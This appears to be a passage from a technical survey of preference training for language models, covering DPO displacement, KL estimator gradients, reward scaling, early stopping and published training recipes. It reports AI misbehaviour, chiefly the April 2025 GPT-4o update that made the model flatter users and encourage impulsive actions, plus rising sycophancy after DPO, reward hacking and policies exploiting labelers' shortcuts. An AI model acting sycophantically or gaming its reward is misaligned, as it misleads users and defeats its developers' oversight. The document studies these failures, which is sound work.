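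Researchers have also reported displacement in models that process images as well as text. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes it to rejected answers that the model already considers unlikely. *ACPO* (2026) proposes constraints that treat the preferred and rejected answers differently.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue for DPO and similar methods. But much of the evidence comes from models released in 2024 or earlier, and even the 2026 experiments on SquaredPO and MixDPO used Llama 3 8B, so it is unclear how severe the effect is in the strongest current models. DPO has also made many models better at following instructions, which Razin and colleagues take as a sign that displacement is often benign outside safety training.

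## Reports from working training runs and deployed models

Developers' reports can show whether failures seen in small experiments also happen in full-size training runs. They rarely establish the cause, because a developer who finds a problem usually fixes it without running a controlled comparison. They also can't show how common failures are, since developers don't have to publish runs that went wrong.

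*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, describes a final training stage, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), that uses a judge model's written feedback to bring answers closer to a charter of values. SDPO seemed to make the 70-billion-parameter model worse, especially at mathematics, so the team released the model without it. After the release, they traced the problem to inconsistent tokenizer settings between two training stages, and SDPO trained stably once they fixed the settings.

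### Reward scale, KL control and collapse into nonsense

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used PPO to train GPT-2 to continue stories and summarise text. In one test, the reward was a known function, a classifier's estimate of how positive a text is, so they could estimate the optimal policy from its formula and compare the PPO-trained policy with it.

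PPO was still well short of the optimum after two million sampled continuations, the number used in the main experiments, but longer training closed most of the gap. This is unusually direct evidence that PPO can approach the theoretical solution in a language model. However, the model had only 124 million parameters, each continuation was 24 tokens long, and the researchers could estimate the optimum only for small KL divergences.

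Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. Each combination of reward and β has only one optimum, so unless the reward models differed, some of these runs had not reached it. In some experiments the team therefore adjusted β during training, by up to 2% per step, to hold the KL divergence near a target. At that rate, β takes about 35 steps to double, so the adjustment can lag behind a sudden change in the policy.

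The scale of the reward also affects the optimum, which depends on the reward divided by β. Doubling every score leaves the ranking of answers unchanged but has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the reward model's scores to have a variance of one on the reference policy's answers, which kept the effect of a given β stable when they retrained the reward model.

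PPO also usually uses a second network, the value network, to predict the reward. Suppose four answers earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, but the network predicts 0.9. The update then makes all four less likely, including the best. An error that is the same for every answer cancels out over many samples, but it adds noise to a small batch. GRPO, which many newer pipelines use, replaces the prediction with the group's average reward, here 0.5, so the update makes the two better answers more likely and the other two less likely.

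Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the positivity classifier collapsed into nonsense. Two samples for the same prompt both contained the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

In one training run, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally lead to gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training still favoured natural language. The optimiser worked well on the reversed reward. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

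### KL penalties with the wrong gradient

A KL penalty can also fail because of how a program estimates it. The exact KL divergence is an average over all possible answers, so programs estimate it from a sample. If ℓ is log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for a sampled answer y, three common estimates are

k1 = ℓ, k2 = ℓ²/2, k3 = ℓ + e^(−ℓ) − 1.

The estimates k1 and k3 equal the true KL divergence on average. But training depends on the gradient of the penalty, and an estimate with the right average can have the wrong gradient. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) explains that many programs put the estimate in the loss and differentiate it directly, which ignores that changing the policy also changes which answers it samples. The paper lists TRL and Open Instruct, two open-source training libraries, among the projects that this mistake might affect.

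With k1 in the loss, the penalty's average gradient is zero because probabilities always add up to one. The penalty therefore only adds noise, although the training log still shows a KL divergence. With k3, the average gradient is that of KL(π_ref ‖ π), which mainly penalizes making the reference policy's answers unlikely and does much less to penalize answers that the reference policy rarely gives.

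*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) show that k2 has the correct gradient even though its average is wrong. This holds only if the sampled answers come from the current policy. If they come from a slightly older one, k2's gradient is biased too, though generally less than the others' gradients.

These errors change the policy that training converges to. Suppose answer A's reward is one point higher than B's and β is 0.5. The table shows how often the policy would give A after training with exact average gradients.

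| Reference policy gives A | Correct gradient | k3 in the loss | k1 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 81% | approaches 100% |
| 1% | 7% | 51% | approaches 100% |

In the second row, k3 leads to a policy that gives A about seven times as often as the intended optimum does. The policy would have converged to the solution of a different problem, even though training could look stable and the logged KL divergence would be accurate.

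*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that subtracting k1 from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did, gives the correct gradient. Using k3 gives a biased gradient, whether it is subtracted from the reward or added to the loss.

*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compares the KL estimators in diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in several steps instead of writing it word by word. With k3, the gradients spiked and training became unstable. With k1 in the loss, the policy drifted freely and the estimated KL divergence fell below zero, which a true KL divergence cannot do. Diffusion models can only approximate an answer's probability, so ordinary language models may be less prone to these failures.

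Some developers leave the penalty out. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on fully open models, reports neither overoptimization nor instability in reinforcement learning without it. Many of the rewards came from programs that check an answer, for example by running code against tests. Such rewards are usually harder to exploit than a reward model, so the result doesn't show that ordinary RLHF is safe without the penalty.

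### Fresh labels and labelers' shortcuts

In their summarisation experiments, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting judgements of the current policy's answers and retrained the reward model 19 times during the run. People preferred the resulting summaries to those of a model trained only on judgements of the original policy's answers, by 64% to 36% for Reddit posts and by a similar margin for news articles. Collecting new judgements during training made no clear difference for story continuations. They caution that results varied considerably between training runs.

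Continuous collection was hard to manage. A bug in any component could break the whole run, and the reward model might already have been trained on a poor labeler's judgements before quality checks identified that person. The team recommended collecting data in batches instead and keeping the reward model fixed during each round of policy training.

Fresh labels don't help if the labelers share a bad habit. The summarisation models trained with reinforcement learning alone learned to copy whole sentences, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. The policy had moved towards what labelers chose, since they preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles, but the researchers thought the human-written summaries better captured the overall message. OpenAI attributes the disagreement to a shortcut that let labelers work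 quickly: "if the summary copies, then select it."

Recent recipes differ in how much they rely on new human judgements. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA trained a reward model on public preference data and some newly collected human judgements. *Rufus-Air* (2026) used an existing open reward model and no new labels. It excluded prompts with complicated instructions because the reward model couldn't score the answers reliably, and it notes that a higher score doesn't always mean a better answer. Excluding these prompts limits the damage from an unreliable reward model but leaves the skill of following complicated instructions to other stages of training.

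### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure in a deployed model came from an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how memory was used and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

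A modest change in the weights can greatly change the optimal policy. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a candid one on the main signal but two points higher on user ratings. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer leads by 0.4. If it has 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. With β at 0.1 and a reference policy that gives both answers equally often, the optimal policy's share of candid answers falls from 98% to 12%. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI has not published its weights.

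Before launching the update, OpenAI ran standard evaluations, which looked good, and trials with a small share of users, who seemed to like the new model. It had no deployment test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results and launched the update.

The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

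The case is strong evidence that users' immediate judgements can favour a policy that the developer, on reflection, considers harmful. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and has not published a training run without the new signal.

Sycophancy can increase without training on user ratings. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3 7B more than doubled after DPO and remained high after reinforcement learning. Half of the main DPO data paired answers from a large model with answers from a much smaller one, and the other half consisted of pairs judged by GPT. Training only on the large-and-small pairs produced more sycophancy than training only on the judged pairs. This comparison isolates the effect of the data better than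 OpenAI's account does, but it doesn't explain why the unjudged pairs produced more sycophancy.

### β and length normalisation in published DPO recipes

Published values of β vary widely, partly because developers use different forms of the DPO loss. The ordinary loss sums the log-ratios of all tokens in an answer, but several recent recipes divide this sum by the answer's length. *Limite 1B* (2026) does so with β = 5, explaining that a summed score grows with the number of tokens and so partly reflects length instead of quality. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the same loss and β on data from OLMo 2, an earlier generation of Olmo. The Apertus team chose β = 25.

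These values are much larger than the usual 0.1, but they are on a different scale. For a 250-token answer, β = 25 in the length-normalised loss gives the total log-ratio the same weight as β = 0.1 in the ordinary loss. For a 1,000-token answer, it is equivalent to β = 0.025, so the pull towards the reference policy is weaker for longer answers.

Dividing by length also changes the optimum. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, solving for the policy gives

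π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(|y| · (r(y) − c)/β),

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and c is a constant that makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to one. At β = 25, an answer with a reward half a point above c becomes 7.4 times as likely if it has 100 tokens and about 22,000 times as likely if it has 500. The proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimum therefore doesn't apply to this loss.

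In preliminary tests on an older 8-billion-parameter model, the Apertus team compared the ordinary DPO loss with a length-normalised version. With the best settings found for each, ordinary DPO raised the average benchmark score by 4.1 points and the length-normalised version raised it by 5.5. The team tried 60 combinations of settings for ordinary DPO and only 22 for the length-normalised version, so a more thorough search doesn't explain the latter's advantage.

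*Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes a different addition to DPO, a loss term that classifies each answer as acceptable or not. DPO alone allows preferred answers to become less likely because its loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. With the added term, the total loss no longer depends only on that gap.

### Why developers stop DPO early

Developers end DPO training before the loss stops falling. The Olmo 3 team made one pass through the data, tried several learning rates and dataset sizes, and selected checkpoints using benchmarks and informal conversations that they call "vibe-tests". They report that early stopping is important for good results, and with a single pass, using a smaller dataset means stopping sooner.

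The Apertus results in the next table show why. They are changes in average benchmark score, relative to the supervised model, after one pass of length-normalised DPO.

| Learning rate | β = 25 | β = 5 | β = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00000001 | 0.0 | no gain | 0.0 |
| 0.0000001 | +3.5 | +4.1 | +3.2 |
| 0.0000005 | +5.1 | +2.5 | no gain |
| 0.000001 | +5.5 | no gain | no gain |

The learning rate doesn't affect the optimum of the loss, so if these runs had converged, each column would show roughly the same result in every row. Instead, the learning rate largely determines how far the policy moves before the data run out. At β = 5, the benefit appears and then disappears as the learning rate increases, much like the rise and fall in overoptimization experiments.

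Using only one test can miss the decline. At β = 5 and a learning rate of 0.0000005, the score on AlpacaEval rose from 5.1% to 44.1%, the highest in this set of runs, but accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, fell from 54.1% to 32.5%. The team selected settings that gave a score of only 30.2% on AlpacaEval but kept reasoning accuracy at 53.6%.

How developers build their data also makes early stopping necessary. For Apertus, 24 models answered each prompt and a judge model scored the answers. The team paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, and in 98% of pairs the two scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. Each pair has one recorded winner, so the DPO loss has no finite optimum.

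For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the preferred answer always came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and nobody judged the individual pairs. The team found this contrast useful for improving reasoning, even though further supervised training on the larger model's answers made their model worse. Training on these pairs has no finite optimum either, and a policy that fitted them perfectly would reproduce the differences between the two models rather than satisfy people's preferences.

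Choosing settings by benchmark score can exaggerate the benefit of preference-based fine-tuning. On an intermediate Apertus model, DPO on the fixed dataset raised the average score by 2.6 points on the development benchmarks but only 1.5 on held-out ones. Online DPO raised it by 3.2 points on the development benchmarks and 2.7 on the held-out ones.

Reinforcement learning runs often end early because computing resources run out. The Olmo team extended a run from 750 steps to 2,300 and stopped for this reason while performance was still improving. Apertus's 8-billion-parameter model also showed no plateau when its run ended after 480 steps. Neither run had converged, even in the weak sense of its scores levelling off.

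### Changes in answer length

Preference training often makes answers longer, but it can also shorten them. When the Apertus team applied the best online DPO settings for the 8-billion-parameter model to an older 70-billion-parameter one, average answer length fell from 280 tokens to 160, the coding score from 60.5% to 44.3%, and the mathematics score from 27.2% to 20.7%. Lowering the learning rate and raising β from 0.1 to 0.25 or 0.35 prevented the decline. Settings that are stable for a small model may therefore fail on a larger one.

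Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards shortened the new 70-billion-parameter model's average answer from 367 tokens to 253. DPO on the fixed dataset then lengthened it to 501. After a further stage of online DPO, the average was 495 tokens and the AlpacaEval score had risen from 25.9% to 59.4%.

Some of this gain may come from the judge favoring longer answers, but the model's score on following checkable instructions changed by no more than one point. Preference training also reduced the share of degenerate outputs, from 10.6% to 3.3% for the large model and from 1.7% to 0.6% for the small one. Preference training therefore does not always produce the repetitive text seen in some DPO experiments.

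### Preference training beside checkable rewards

In 2026, developers commonly combine preference training with reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, but they don't agree on the order.

| Recipe | Stages after supervised training | Source of the preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable and judged rewards | A large model's answers over a small model's |
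| Apertus 1.5 8B | Checkable rewards, online DPO, then SDPO | An AI judge |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Checkable rewards, DPO on fixed data, then online DPO | AI judges |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Mainly checkable rewards, software engineering, then RLHF | A reward model trained on human preferences |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | DPO with an added loss, then four stages of reinforcement learning | Whether the answer was correct |
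| Rufus-Air | Reinforcement learning for reasoning and coding, then against a reward model | An open reward model |

*Thomson* (2026) describes two stages of DPO, the second of which prepared the model for reinforcement learning on research tasks. After the first stage, most skills improved, but coding and writing declined slightly. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a single stage that mixes two kinds of reward by sending each answer either to a program that checks it or to a reward model.

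The order of training stages matters because a later stage can undo the effect of an earlier one. DPO raised the AlpacaEval score of Olmo 3 Think 32B from 69.1% to 78.6%. Reinforcement learning then lowered it to 74.2%, and the extended run lowered it back to 69.1%. During that extension, the score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6% to 68.1%. In the Apertus pipeline, preference training came later and the final AlpacaEval score was high. When each stage has its own objective and stops early, the final policy isn't the optimum of any one objective.

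Training on many tasks at once may reduce this problem. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), this was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than training in separate stages. For Nemotron 3 Super, training on one kind of task at a time caused severe drops in scores on other benchmarks.

Preference training can also improve skills that a program can check. On IFEval, the supervised version of Apertus 1.5 8B scored 80.2%. DPO on the fixed dataset left the score almost unchanged at 80.0%, while online DPO raised it to 86.1%, about the same as the 85.8% from reinforcement learning with a program checking whether answers followed the instructions. Reinforcement learning and online DPO together raised it to 89.6%. Training on new answers from the current policy seems to have helped, although the online and fixed-data versions also used different judges and settings.

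These recipes use DPO or reinforcement learning against a reward model, and none describes a preference stage that trains toward the equilibrium of a preference game. The Apertus judges score each answer separately, so their labels for a prompt can't form a cycle. This is a small sample of mostly open models, and developers of closed models may use unpublished methods.
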